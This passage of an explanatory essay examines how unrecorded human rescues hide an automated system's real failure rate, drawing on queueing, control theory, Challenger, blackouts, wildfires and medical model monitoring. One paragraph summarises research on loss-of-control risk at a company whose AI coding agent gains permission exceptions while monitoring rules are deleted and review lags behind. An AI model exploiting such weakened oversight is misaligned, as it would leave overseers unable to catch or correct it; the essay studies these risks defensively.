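When calls double from 60 to 120 an hour, missed calls rise from about 1 an hour to about 26. Even if operators perfectly handle every call they answer, the catch rate falls from about 98% to about 79%, although neither the software nor the operators' skill has gotten worse. At 120 calls an hour, a fifth of the operators are still idle on average, because calls arrive at random, in bunches with gaps between them.

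These figures are based on the assumptions that calls arrive independently at a steady average rate, that any operator can take any call, that vans do not retry missed calls, and that operators work at the same pace however busy they are. Only the average length of a call matters, so individual calls can be shorter or longer than five minutes. Independence is the least realistic assumption. A snowstorm or a mistake in a shared map would make dozens of vans call at once, and operators would then miss more calls than the formula gives for the same average rate. Operators who rush when busy would be free sooner, but their rescues might be worse.

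Daily averages hide much of this. If the control room gets 60 calls an hour for 23 hours and 120 calls in the remaining hour, it misses about 51 calls that day, half of them in the busy hour.

If a van can stop safely and wait, its call can join a queue, so the rescue is late rather than missed. The standard queueing formula, which also assumes a particular random spread of call lengths, predicts that at 60 calls an hour about 4% of vans wait, for a minute on average. At 108 an hour, two-thirds of them wait, for an average of five minutes. At 120 an hour, handling the calls would take all of ten operators' time, with no gaps between calls, so the queue never settles and tends to keep growing. A queue is no use to a van that is drifting into the next lane, because it needs help immediately.

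David Woods, an engineer who studies how organisations cope with surprises, calls a system *saturated* when responding to current demands has used up its capacity to respond to new ones. *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) connects saturation with *decompensation*, a pattern of collapse that *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (Woods and Branlat) illustrates with examples from urban firefighting and crisis management. In decompensation, people or automatic controls at first offset a growing disturbance, and results stay normal. Then they run out of capacity, and results get worse quickly. Spare capacity is thus a slow variable, and until it runs out, steady results can conceal the trouble, as they did from the first officer of flight 610.

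Automatic controls can hide trouble in the same way. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge warned that they can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects until it is beyond control. She concluded that the controls should also monitor what they regulate for unusual movements.

Woods's 2018 paper briefly states a theory whose support comes from case studies of places such as emergency departments and intensive care units. These studies show people adapting to cope and sometimes becoming unable to adapt any further. They do not establish how often that happens or at what load.

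### How a good record can lower the catch rate

At 60 calls an hour, half the van company's operators are idle at any moment. A manager who counts crashes and sees very few could reasonably conclude that the control room is overstaffed. If she cuts it from ten operators to seven, missed calls rise from about 1 an hour to about 7. With five operators, they reach 17. If she instead keeps all ten and doubles the fleet, missed calls rise to the 26 an hour shown in the table, or more if the new vans go to towns where the software works less well.

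Her reasoning would be right if the vans were like the robot at Station Road, because then few crashes would mean few failures. But a good record is evidence for both explanations, so it favours cuts only if something else, such as a count of rescues, shows that the software deserves the credit. Woods thinks managers tend to get this wrong because people who anticipate trouble and fill gaps make it easy for others to miss the need for spare capacity and cut the resources that provide it. In a set of slides, Woods (2019) describes a "law of fluency", by which skilled work hides the difficulty of the demands it meets.

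The most thorough evidence that a good record changes how an organisation thinks about a danger comes from NASA's space shuttle programme. The shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, when the rubber-like O-rings sealing a joint in a booster rocket failed. Engineers had seen O-ring damage on flights for years before. In *System Effects*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how they came to accept it. After a flight with damage, the next would have less or none, which convinced them that they had fixed the problem. Unusually bad damage came with circumstances so odd that it seemed unlikely to recur. Damage that kept recurring came to look like normal operation. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the damage was no threat. Vaughan calls this process, in which people come to accept departures from expected performance, the *normalization of deviance*.

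In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), Vaughan recounts that she chose Challenger as a case of organisational misconduct because a presidential commission had reported that managers broke rules to launch on time. She worked through more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and the transcripts of 160 interviews by government investigators, and conducted her own interviews. About a year into the project, she examined three of the most controversial supposed violations and found that they complied with NASA's rules. She concluded that the accident resulted from mistake rather than misconduct.

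The link between the launch record and the safety cuts is weaker. The commission found that NASA reduced its safety workforce while the flight rate was rising, and that 24 launches without a failure had reinforced its leaders' belief that the shuttle was ready for routine service. But Vaughan attributes much of the pressure for savings to budget decisions by the White House and Congress, so the safe launches may have made the cuts easier without causing them. Those launches were also weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, 24 flights would all be safe more than a third of the time.

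In 2003 foam debris, another long-familiar problem, destroyed the shuttle Columbia. The official investigators, with Vaughan on their staff, found much the same pattern. But both accidents happened at one agency, and researchers studied them because they ended in disaster, so the accidents don't show how often engineers accept an anomaly and turn out to be right. They are also only an analogy for unseen rescues, because the shuttle had survived the damage on earlier flights without anyone stepping in.

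The catch rate can fall without any cut in staff if operators lose skill. Bainbridge observed that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially judging when and how strongly to act. An experienced process operator moves a plant smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Someone who has spent years watching an automatic system may have become inexperienced again. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they rarely use. An operator who has not been running the plant also lacks an up-to-date picture of its state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to build one.

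Watching doesn't keep people ready either. She cited experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also reported concern that the automated plants of her day were "riding on" the skills of the former manual operators who monitored them, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Ironically, she concluded, the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

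Bainbridge's argument rests on other people's experiments and examples from industry, and she collected no data on how fast rescue skill declines. Operators at one automated plant she knew of may have avoided this decline, because they switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present, presumably to keep up their skills. Unless someone logged the switching, the plant's records would have counted their work as the automation's.

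Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, look for similar erosion at a generic company that uses an AI agent to write its own code. They use public documents to map how the company's safeguards depend on one another, and ask how ordinary adjustments might weaken them. In the pattern they call correlated control drift, staff grant more and more exceptions to the agent's permissions and delete monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. The volume of code grows, but reviewers get no more time to check it. Each change makes sense by itself, but they all reduce the margin for error because they respond to the same pressures.

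Correlated errors undo the benefit of having several safeguards. If an automated monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10% of bad code, and do so independently, only 1% gets past both. If they come to miss the same code, 10% gets past both, even though each one's miss rate is unchanged.

The two 2026 papers differ most on whether failures and catches change independently. Srivastava and Sah treat them as separate terms that an organisation can improve independently, and they assume that the failure probability does not change with the level of automation. They admit that this assumption may not hold at Knight Capital, where heavy automation may have discouraged testing. Carlucci and colleagues describe the terms changing together. When a company upgrades its model, for example, the kinds of failure change overnight, while the monitors remain tuned to the old model. Over longer periods, the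 agent's own code becomes part of the tests and baselines that people use to judge its later work.

Srivastava and Sah's calculation applies to a system that does not change, and Carlucci and colleagues give reasons why a system may change. Neither paper includes measurements. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that their patterns occur in practice, and they don't estimate how likely the patterns are because companies don't publish the necessary data. They also used a language model to suggest candidate patterns, so their list may be skewed or incomplete.

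### Does the measured risk already include the people?

One objection to most of this argument is that a deployed system includes its people, so its observed harm rate is its real risk. Bainbridge herself quoted an earlier paper's remark that "automated systems still are man-machine systems". Nobody boards an airliner that has an autopilot but no pilots, so a failure rate for the autopilot alone describes an aircraft that no passenger will fly in.

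The observed rate is enough for some purposes. An insurer pricing next year's cover for Mill Street needs only the 0.1 per 1,000, provided the pharmacy keeps the same robot and pharmacist and fills about as many prescriptions. A patient choosing between the two pharmacies can treat them as equally safe. Giving Mill Street a worse rating because its robot makes more mistakes would penalise it for employing a good pharmacist. In general, the observed rate predicts future harm as long as staffing, load, skill and the pattern of failures are stable.

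The harm count stops being a useful guide when someone uses it to decide whether to keep the people who intervene. The objection assumes a pharmacist is present, so it doesn't help the owner decide whether to replace her with a locker. Nor does it help a supermarket that wants to buy the Mill Street robot and run it without a pharmacist. That buyer needs the underlying failure rate, which the pharmacy's harm count doesn't measure.

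The prediction also fails if the rescuers change without anyone deciding to replace them. The safe arrival of flight 043, for example, was a poor guide to how a different crew would cope with the same fault the next morning.

The harm rate can also stay the same while conditions change. Suppose the Mill Street robot's mistakes gradually double to 20 per 1,000 while the pharmacist checks harder and catches 99.5% of them. The pharmacy still harms 0.1 patients per 1,000, so the owner sees no change. But the pharmacist now has twice as many mistakes to catch and less time for anything unexpected, and if she slips back to catching 99%, harm will double.

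So anyone relying on the objection has to use other evidence to check whether its conditions hold. Woods proposes comparing a system's remaining capacity with current and upcoming demands. Carlucci and colleagues suggest more specific measures for an AI company, including the volume of agent-written code relative to reviewers' capacity, the delay between an alert and an intervention, and the number and age of exceptions to the agent's permissions. For the van company, the simplest approach would be to track calls per operator in the busiest hour and test operators' skill with regular drills. If calls per operator climb from 6 to 12 an hour, the company should stop relying on last year's crash rate, even if crashes have not yet increased.

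## What research on control variables shows

A van company's crash rate can stay flat while its operators get busier, much as a heated room stays at 20 degrees on a cold night. Something counteracts the disturbance, so the quantity people watch barely changes. Control engineers and psychologists have worked out how this affects data. Researchers who study power grids, lakes and forests have also examined whether years of successful control make the eventual failures larger.

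### The thermostat problem

Suppose the owner of a house with a good thermostat records the outdoor temperature, the indoor temperature and the boiler's fuel use every day for a year. The outdoor temperature varies by 30 degrees and fuel use varies with it, but the indoor temperature stays at about 20 degrees. Someone who compared the indoor temperature with each of the other two measurements could wrongly conclude that neither the weather nor the boiler affects it. Economists call this "Milton Friedman's thermostat", because Friedman compared a successful central bank to a thermostat.

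A short formula gives the size of the effect. Let *d* be the disturbance, here the amount by which the weather would move the indoor temperature if nobody heated the house. The controller responds with an action *a*, which is −*g* times whatever deviation from the target remains, so *g* is the strength of control. The remaining deviation is *d* + *a*, which works out at *d*/(1 + *g*). The thermometer also picks up some noise *e* that the controller cannot act on, such as brief draughts. The recorded deviation *y* is therefore

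*y* = *d*/(1 + *g*) + *e*

Suppose *d* and *e* are independent, and their standard deviations, which measure typical variation, are 10 and 1. The *correlation* between two quantities measures how closely they follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. The correlation between *y* and *d* is 10/(1 + *g*) divided by the standard deviation of *y*.

| Strength of control, *g* | Standard deviation of *y* | Correlation of *y* with *d* | Standard deviation of the action |
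|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.05 | 0.995 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 9.0 |
| 99 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 9.9 |

The weather is equally harsh in all three rows. With 50 readings, an analyst could not tell a correlation of 0.10 from zero.

The action contains the missing information. At *g* = 99, it is −0.99 times the disturbance, so a record of the action is nearly a record of the weather with the sign reversed. Subtracting the action from *y* leaves *d* + *e*, the readings an unheated house would have given, and their correlation with the weather is 0.995 again.

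The Mill Street pharmacist's catches are just as informative. If the pharmacy fills 10,000 prescriptions a month and the robot's mistakes double from 100 to 200, she will catch 198 instead of 99, assuming her catch rate stays at 99%. The number of patients harmed will rise only from one a month to two, which could easily be chance.

The subtraction works only if the analyst knows how much each unit of action changes the result. The analyst has to convert litres of fuel into degrees, and rescues into harm prevented. In the pharmacy example, each caught error counts as one patient saved, but few rescues are that simple to convert.

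### Causes without correlations

Researchers often try to infer causes from non-experimental data. Much of the software for this relies on an assumption called *faithfulness*, roughly "no causation without correlation". The assumption could fail if two effects of the same cause cancelled exactly. According to *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020), mathematicians have proved that exact cancellations are vanishingly rare in broad classes of systems without feedback loops. Apparent cancellations, however, turn up surprisingly often in limited samples.

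A controller cancels disturbances by design, so the cancellation doesn't require a coincidence. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) demonstrates this by simulating a simple feedback loop. The controller's output changes at a rate 100 times the gap between the target and the controlled variable, which is the sum of the output and a slowly varying random disturbance. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the controlled variable varied about 1/23 as much as the disturbance.

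| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
| Controlled variable and output | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and output | No, only through the controlled variable | −0.999 |

An analyst who trusted these correlations would draw the one direct link that does not exist and leave out the ones that do.

The correlation is only 0.002 because the controller changes its output at a rate proportional to the error. A quantity that ends a period at the value where it started has zero correlation with its own rate of change over that period, because each rise through a given level is matched by a fall through the same level. The output is therefore almost uncorrelated with the error, and running the simulation for longer does not increase the correlation.

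Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 as indistinguishable from zero, which is slightly too strong a claim for the correlation of 0.043. By his equations, this correlation should equal the fraction of the disturbance that gets through, which is 1/23, or 0.043. He also reports that the numbers varied between runs only in the third decimal place. An analyst with enough data could therefore find the link, but would need more data when control is better.

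Recording the action helps less if some disturbances go unmeasured. In another simulation, Kennaway let the analyst measure disturbances accounting for 90% of the variation, but not the other 10%. The controller's output still had a correlation of −0.947 with the measured part, so it remained a good indicator of how much disturbance the controller was offsetting. But the sum of the output and the measured disturbance, which would predict the controlled variable perfectly if nothing were hidden, had a correlation of only 0.132 with that variable. The hidden 10% was much larger than the small errors the analyst was trying to predict. Similarly, a count of rescues can show how hard people are working to prevent accidents, but not which accident they will fail to prevent.

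Kennaway acknowledges that a plot or a more general statistic can sometimes reveal a connection that correlation misses. The current through a capacitor depends entirely on how fast the voltage changes, yet current and voltage have zero correlation. When he plots one against the other using frequent readings, the points trace visible curves. But if the voltage varies randomly and the readings are too far apart, the points form a shapeless cloud and no statistic can recover the link. Monitoring often takes readings far apart, as Lion Air's did with one set of log entries for a whole flight.

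These results come from mathematics and simulation, and Kennaway leaves open how badly feedback distorts the analysis of real data such as brain scans. Many of the methods he criticises assume there are no feedback loops, so he has not shown that they fail on the problems they were designed for. But an analyst who does not know that people are intervening has no reason to think her system violates that assumption.

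### Measuring a system while something controls it

Engineers face a related difficulty when they need to know how a machine responds but cannot switch off its controls. They call this task *closed-loop identification*.

Suppose a heater warms a room by 2 degrees for each kilowatt, and a thermostat adds 3 kilowatts for each degree the room is below target. An engineer who doesn't know how effective the heater is plots temperature against heating power. The points fall on a line that slopes the wrong way, with the room a third of a degree colder for each extra kilowatt. A heater twice as effective would keep the room closer to its target, but the slope would not change, because it depends only on the thermostat's rule.

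The engineer can fix this by deliberately changing the target, but not by taking more readings of the same kind. Suppose the engineer raises the target by one degree on days picked at random, so that the changes are unrelated to the weather. On those days, the heater gives on average 0.43 kilowatts more and the room is 0.86 degrees warmer. Dividing 0.86 by 0.43 gives the correct answer of 2 degrees per kilowatt.

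If staff intervene most when an automated system is doing worst, an analyst of that system has the same problem as the engineer. Interventions will be associated with bad results, as they were for the drivers on ice, no matter how much they help. Similarly, doctors may give the most intensive treatment to the patients a model rates as most at risk. Measuring the effect of the interventions requires a change in how often people intervene that is unrelated to how badly the system is doing.

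Interfering with the controlled variable itself is less informative. Kennaway gives the example of a candle next to a thermostat. The candle warms the thermostat, the heating turns down, and the rest of the room gets colder. An observer who knew about the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a candle detector. To hold the temperature at a chosen value, she would have to overpower the heating system, and would then observe it in a state it never normally reaches.

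### The test for the controlled variable

The psychologist William Powers used the missing correlation. His *perceptual control theory* holds that people and animals act to keep their perceptions close to some target, so understanding what someone is doing requires finding out which perception they are controlling. His method for finding it is the *test for the controlled variable*.

An observer might guess that a driver on a windy road is controlling the car's position in its lane. To test this, the observer needs a disturbance that would clearly move the car if nobody steered, such as a crosswind strong enough to push it 2 metres sideways. If the car moves 2 metres, nobody is controlling its position. If it moves only 10 centimetres, something is probably opposing the wind, and the observer looks for what it is. The steering wheel is the obvious candidate because it turns into the wind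 whenever the wind blows. The driver also has to be able to sense the car's position, so covering the windscreen should make the control fail, which is safer to test in a simulator.

The comparison also measures how strong the control is. In the formula for *y*, feedback divides the effect of a disturbance by 1 + *g*, so if a car moves a twentieth of the expected distance, *g* is about 19.

In 1978, Powers published tracking experiments that fit this account. According to an article by supporters of the theory in The Psychologist, participants used a joystick to keep a cursor where they wanted it while a computer pushed it around at random. The cursor's position had little correlation with their joystick movements. This is hard to reconcile with the view that behaviour is simply a response to a stimulus, because the cursor was the only thing on the screen to respond to. On that view, people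 who track better should show a stronger correlation. A later experiment varied the difficulty and found a very low correlation however well people tracked.

In *Stimulus-Response vs. Control*, an online demonstration by the psychologist Richard Marken, the computer applies the same disturbance in two periods of a tracking task. The person's hand movements are virtually identical in both. The action is a good record of the disturbance, as it is with the thermostat.

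The obvious guess about the controlled variable can still be wrong. In another experiment, two participants used a mouse to keep a cursor level with a target that moved up and down a screen. They seemed to be controlling the vertical distance between the cursor and the target, but they might have been controlling the angle of the line from one to the other, which was also zero when the two were level. To distinguish these possibilities, the experiment used five horizontal gaps between cursor and target, from 0 to 980 pixels. Each participant did ten one-minute trials.

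A wider gap doesn't change the vertical distance but makes the angle less sensitive to it, so someone controlling the angle should track worse as the gap grows, and both participants did. Because the participants could not change the gap, the experiment compared their results with two computer models. The model that controlled distance accounted for about 51% of the variation in performance across the gaps, and the model that controlled angle accounted for 99%. The distance model could fit the results as well only if it was set not to respond to small distances, with a separate threshold for each of four gaps. Even then, it followed the participants' moment-to-moment movements less closely than an angle model with a little added noise.

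An analyst of an automated system could make the same kind of mistake by assuming that control-room staff are keeping collisions down when they are actually keeping the queue of waiting vans short. The two would look the same until something affected collisions but not the queue, such as a fault that made vans drive badly without calling for help.

The test has several limits. The observer needs a fairly good model of the system to know how far the variable would have moved without control. A variable may also stay steady without a controller. A heavy stone building keeps an even temperature because its walls warm and cool slowly, and Kennaway points out that a nail can hold something still without controlling it. The controller must be able to handle the disturbance, because a hurricane would move the car whether or not anyone was steering. This matters most when the controller is a group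 of busy people, since a test that uses up their spare capacity could cause an accident they would otherwise have prevented.

The evidence on people is also thin. One literature search found 13 studies, with 53 participants in all, that simulated tracking with a model based on Powers's theory. These studies support the claim that people control what they perceive while following a target on a screen, but they provide much less evidence that all behaviour works this way, as the theory holds. The test for automated systems needs only the weaker claim that someone may be opposing the disturbance.

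A successful test shows that something is controlling the variable now, but not how long the control will last or what is happening to the rest of the system in the meantime.

### Blackouts and spare capacity

The most developed example of a slow variable comes from the electricity grid. *Effects of demand control on the complex dynamics of electric power* (2020) describes a standard way of modelling the grid on two time scales. On the fast scale, a line fails, its power shifts to other lines, and some of those fail too. On the slow scale, demand grows, companies add generators, and engineers respond to past failures.

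The simplest model in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) treats a blackout as a chain reaction in which each failed component causes some average number of further failures. If that number is 0.5, one initial failure leads to 2 failures in total on average. If it is 0.9, the total is 10, and at 0.99 it is 100. The number of further failures each failure causes rises with the load on the grid, because a heavily loaded line shifts more power to its neighbours when it fails, and they have less spare capacity to carry it.

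Load on a power grid tends to rise until the grid is near the point where chains of failures stop dying out. Blackouts are rare when the grid has plenty of spare capacity, and it is economical to carry more power on the same lines. When spare capacity gets too low, blackouts become common enough to prompt upgrades. Dobson and colleagues simulated a grid with this slow adjustment and found that it settled near that critical point.

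In a power grid, people control the number of small blackouts, while load builds up relative to the grid's capacity. Preventing small blackouts also removes some of the events that would have led to upgrades, while demand keeps growing. Dobson and colleagues report that an upgrade that reduces blackouts at first could eventually make large ones more frequent. Newman, Carreras and colleagues, in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, also studied mitigation with a simulated grid that undergoes continual upgrades. Both papers have the same four authors, so they are not independent evidence.

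The field data support only part of the theory. In records from North America, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and China, the frequency of blackouts falls with size roughly as a *power law*, in proportion to size raised to a fixed power, mostly between −1.6 and −2. With a power of −2, blackouts of 1,000 to 2,000 megawatts are a tenth as common as those of 100 to 200 megawatts but ten times as large, so the two groups cost the same in total if cost is proportional to size. With a power of −1.6, the larger blackouts are a quarter as common and cost about two and a half times as much in total. In *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016) later reached a similar conclusion from the historical record of the western North American grid, where large blackouts pose more risk than medium-sized ones.

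So a utility that judged its safety by the number of blackouts would mostly be counting the small ones, which matter least. But we can't tell from a power law alone what produced it. In *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*, Weron and Simonsen analysed 19 years of North American blackouts and questioned whether grids drive themselves to a critical point. If they don't, large blackouts are still a serious risk, but the argument that preventing small blackouts makes large ones more likely has much less support. None of these data sets compares a grid that suppressed its small blackouts with a similar one that did not.

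### Lakes, fisheries and rangeland

People who manage ecosystems also like steady results, such as a similar fish catch every year or a lake that stays clear. In *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems*, Carpenter, Brock and colleagues (2015) used established mathematical models of a lake polluted by nutrients, a harvested wild population, and livestock on rangeland to study what happens when managers keep damping variation over periods of two to four years. They concluded that controlling short-term variation leads to long-term fragility.

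In these models, managers control the variation from year to year, while the ecosystem becomes more vulnerable to a sudden change for the worse. Carpenter and colleagues suggest this happens because damping the variation cancels the signals that resilience is declining and removes pressures that might have built up a tolerance of stress. Both reasons bear directly on hidden interventions.

A hypothetical fishery shows how intervention can hide a warning sign. Suppose the stock normally recovers half of any deviation within a year. Random yearly shocks then make it swing by about 1.15 times the size of a typical shock. If the stock weakens and recovers only a tenth of each deviation, the swings double to about 2.3, and anyone watching would see that something was wrong. But if managers restock and close fishing grounds, removing another 40% of each deviation, the swings stay at 1.15. The weakening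 would then show up only in records of how much the managers intervened, if they kept any.

In this example, the weakening has an outside cause and the managers only conceal it. Carpenter and colleagues go further and claim that damping variation can itself contribute to the fragility, though they support this with models rather than field data. *Should I stay or should I go* models hunter-gatherers who move between habitats to steady their food supply, and finds a similar trade-off.

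### Wildfires that crews cannot put out

Firefighters put out most wildfires while they are small. The usual criticism is that the unburned grass and dead wood stay in the forest and feed a worse fire later, which makes fuel the slow variable. Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) call this argument the suppression paradox in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe and accentuates impacts of climate change*, but their own study is about something else.

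Wildfire researchers have described a "suppression bias". Crews can put out mild fires much more easily than extreme ones, so the fires that escape are disproportionately extreme. Suppose a region has 95 mild fires and 5 extreme ones a year. If nobody fought them, the mild fires would burn 100 hectares each and the extreme ones 1,000 hectares each, so the extreme fires would account for 34% of the burned area. If crews stop every mild fire at one hectare, the extreme fires account for 98%, even though no fire has become worse and the total area burned has fallen by about two-thirds.

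To measure this bias, Kreider and colleagues simulated millions of fires in conditions typical of forests in western North America. They simulated each fire under five policies, including no suppression, with the same weather and fuel. With maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, compared with 4% without suppression. The share of each fire that burned at high severity more than doubled on average. Average severity increased by as much as it did in the model after 102 years of climate change without suppression.

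Maximum fire suppression reduced the total area burned. But as the climate dried, the area burned grew by 5.0% a year with maximum suppression, compared with 1.8% without suppression, because a drier climate makes more fires impossible for crews to stop. A trend calculated from the suppressed fires alone would be a misleading measure of how fast the underlying danger was growing.

In this study, crews control the spread of mild fires, but each simulated fire starts afresh, so putting one out adds no fuel for the next. The researchers varied the amount of fuel only as a separate condition that suppression did not affect. They therefore think they may have underestimated the full effect of suppression. For the same reason, their results aren't evidence that putting out small fires causes large ones later.

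The simulated pattern resembles American records, in which 1% of fires account for 98% of the burned area. However, crews suppress some fires in almost every landscape, so hardly any landscapes without suppression are available for comparison. Fires in protected areas, where crews intervene less, tend to be less severe, as Kreider and colleagues would expect. But those areas may also differ in terrain and vegetation.

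*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* reports the opposite result from another simulation, of Mediterranean landscapes. The strongest form of active suppression cut the burned area by up to about 89%, and the share burned by large fires fell from the 82–85% seen without suppression. A more opportunistic strategy cut the total burned area by only 9–11%. The effect on large fires evidently depends on which fires crews can stop. Kreider and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a policy that left mild fires largely alone and concentrated on intense ones. The average share of a fire that burned at high severity fell by about a sixth.

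### When small failures do not store up large ones

Suppressing small failures makes large ones worse only if the small ones reduced whatever causes the large ones. A mild fire uses up fuel, and a small blackout may lead a power company to build another line. In contrast, a thermostat that keeps a house warm for ten winters does not store up cold. Similarly, when a pharmacist stops a robot's wrong prescription, the robot is no more likely to make a mistake the next day, and it is less likely to if she reports the mistake and an engineer fixes its cause.

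Even where risk does build up, people can reduce it directly. Foresters deliberately light fires in safe weather, and a grid operator can require a fixed amount of spare capacity even if there has been no recent blackout. Suppression is also safer if it works on large failures as well as small ones, as a design change to MCAS did and a pilot's trimming did not.

The selection effect in the fire study applies to automated systems more readily than the build-up of fuel does. If people catch the easy failures, the remaining accidents will mostly be difficult ones. A safety manager who reads only accident reports may then think that the software fails rarely and in unusual ways, when it also fails often in ordinary ways that operators correct. She might also see the average accident become more serious as her operators improve, and wrongly conclude that their rescues are making later failures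 worse. A count of all failures, caught and uncaught, would correct both mistakes.

The case for a build-up is weaker, because none of the studies of grids, ecosystems or fires measured people rescuing an automated system. They do offer reasons to look for three slow variables. The first is the operators' skill, which may fade if the automation handles every minor difficulty. The second is the amount of work an organisation hands to a system because nothing has gone wrong yet, which resembles the growing load on a grid. The third is the number of known but unfixed faults, which may grow because the people who could fix them don't feel the effects, as happened when the hospital linen kept running out.

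Some fire researchers favour letting more mild fires burn where it is safe. A delivery company could likewise let its software occasionally send a parcel to the wrong depot, instead of having a clerk quietly redirect it, so that the developers find out. But if the clerk redirects the parcel and records the correction, the developers can learn most of what they would from a lost parcel, and the customer still gets the delivery. Forests have no equivalent option, because fuel stays on the ground after crews put out a fire. Recording corrections will not keep operators in practice or free up their time, which requires drills and spare staff.

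## When treatment changes the outcome a medical model predicts

When operators or pharmacists catch a machine's mistakes without recording them, the machine looks safer than it is. In hospitals, unrecorded work can also make an accurate model look wrong. Suppose a model flags a patient as likely to develop a serious infection, a doctor gives antibiotics early, and the patient stays well. The data now show a high predicted risk and no serious infection, just as they would after a false alarm.

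### A recalibration that brings the risk back

Suppose a model correctly predicts that a group of patients has a 30% risk of a complication if untreated. A preventive drug halves the risk. The hospital advises doctors to consider the drug for anyone whose predicted risk is above 25%, and doctors give it to 60% of the group, more or less at random. The monitoring data don't show who received it.

Of every 1,000 patients, 600 get the drug and 400 do not. The complication occurs in 90 of the treated patients and 120 of the untreated patients, for a total of 210, or 21%.

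An analyst who compares the predicted risk of 30% with the observed rate of 21% will conclude that the model overestimates the risk. She *recalibrates* it, adjusting its predictions to match the observed rates. The same kind of patient now gets a prediction of 21%, below the threshold, so doctors stop giving the drug and the complication rate returns to 30%. At the next review, the model seems to underestimate the risk. If she raises the prediction to 30% again, the cycle restarts.

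As with the pharmacies, the analyst can't work out the underlying rate from the observed rate alone. The observed rate would also be 21% if the untreated risk were 42% and every patient received the drug. If the hospital recorded who received the drug, the analyst could compare 120 complications in 400 untreated patients with 90 in 600 treated patients, and would not change the model.

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term *performative prediction* in 2020 for predictions that change the outcome they are about. They studied when repeated retraining stops changing the model's predictions. In the example it never does, because any prediction above 25% leads to a rate of 21%, and any lower prediction leads to a rate of 30%.

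Doctors may respond more gradually. Suppose the share of patients they treat is always twice the predicted risk, so they still treat 60% when the model predicts 30%. Repeated recalibration then moves the prediction from 30% to 21%, then to 23.7%, then to 22.9%, until it settles at about 23.1%. At that point doctors treat 46% of patients, 23.1% have the complication, and the model looks perfectly calibrated. But its prediction is well below the untreated risk, and about two more patients in every hundred have the complication than when the model predicted 30%.

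### Monitoring only the untreated patients

Medical statisticians have called this problem *confounding medical interventions*. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows when a hospital can monitor a model despite it.

They first define the model's target as the *potential outcome under standard care*, meaning what would happen to the patient without any extra treatment. Their example is TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. It estimates the probability that a patient will go into septic shock on standard care alone. Earlier studies found that TREWS reduced deaths in hospital, and that its alerts made doctors quicker and more likely to order antibiotics. For a patient who gets antibiotics, the outcome under standard care is counterfactual, so the hospital can't check the prediction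 against it.

One solution is to monitor only the patients who received standard care, since no extra treatment altered their outcomes. But doctors mostly give extra treatment to patients with high predicted risks, so those who receive only standard care are not typical. Suppose a hospital has 500 patients with a 10% risk and 500 with a 30% risk, and the model predicts both correctly. Doctors give extra treatment only to the high-risk group.

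| Share of high-risk patients treated | Untreated patients | Complications among them | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% |
| 60% | 700 | 110 | 15.7% |
| 90% | 550 | 65 | 11.8% |

As doctors come to trust the model, the rate among untreated patients falls by almost half, although neither the patients nor the model has changed. The same shift in the mix of untreated patients distorts other overall measures, such as the share of predictions that turn out wrong. But at each level of predicted risk, the rate among untreated patients stays at 10% or 30%. Feng and colleagues therefore monitor *calibration*, the match between predicted and actual rates at each level of risk. They prove that this works without estimating how often doctors treat patients, if one of two conditions holds.

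The first is *conditional exchangeability*. Among patients with the same predicted risk, those whom doctors treat must have the same average untreated risk as those they don't. This holds if doctors decide from the prediction alone, or from the prediction and other recorded facts that the analyst also adjusts for, but not if they also go by an unmeasured confounder, such as how ill the patient looks.

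The second condition, *time-constant selection bias*, allows for an unmeasured confounder as long as the distortion it causes stays the same. Suppose patients with a prediction of 30% have an untreated risk of 30%, but doctors treat the ones who look sicker, so only 24% of the rest have the complication. If the untreated risk for the whole group later rises to 36% and the rate among the untreated rises to 30%, the analyst will underestimate the risk by 6 percentage points both times but correctly measure the 6-point increase. The condition could hold if doctors always treat certain patients because of how sick they look, then add others because of the model. It would fail if doctors came to trust the model less and relied more on how sick patients look.

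### The CUSUM chart

Feng and colleagues adapted the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart, which dates from 1954, to detect a change. The original method assumes that the analyst already knows how the process behaves when it is working properly. A factory may know this, but a hospital has to estimate it while monitoring. Their procedure has five steps.

1. Gather outcomes for an initial group of untreated patients, from a period when nothing is thought to have changed, and estimate the complication rate at each predicted risk.
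2. Give each new untreated patient a *score* for how far the outcome departs from what earlier patients would suggest. In the simplest version, the score is 1 for a complication or 0 for none, minus the expected risk.
3. Add up the scores from every possible starting point to the present, and keep the total that is furthest from zero. The chart tries every starting point because nobody knows when a change might have begun.
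4. Simulate outcomes for the same patients many times as if nothing had changed, and set a limit that only a chosen share of the simulated charts would have crossed by now.
5. Raise an alarm if the real total is over the limit. Otherwise, update the estimates and wait for the next patient.

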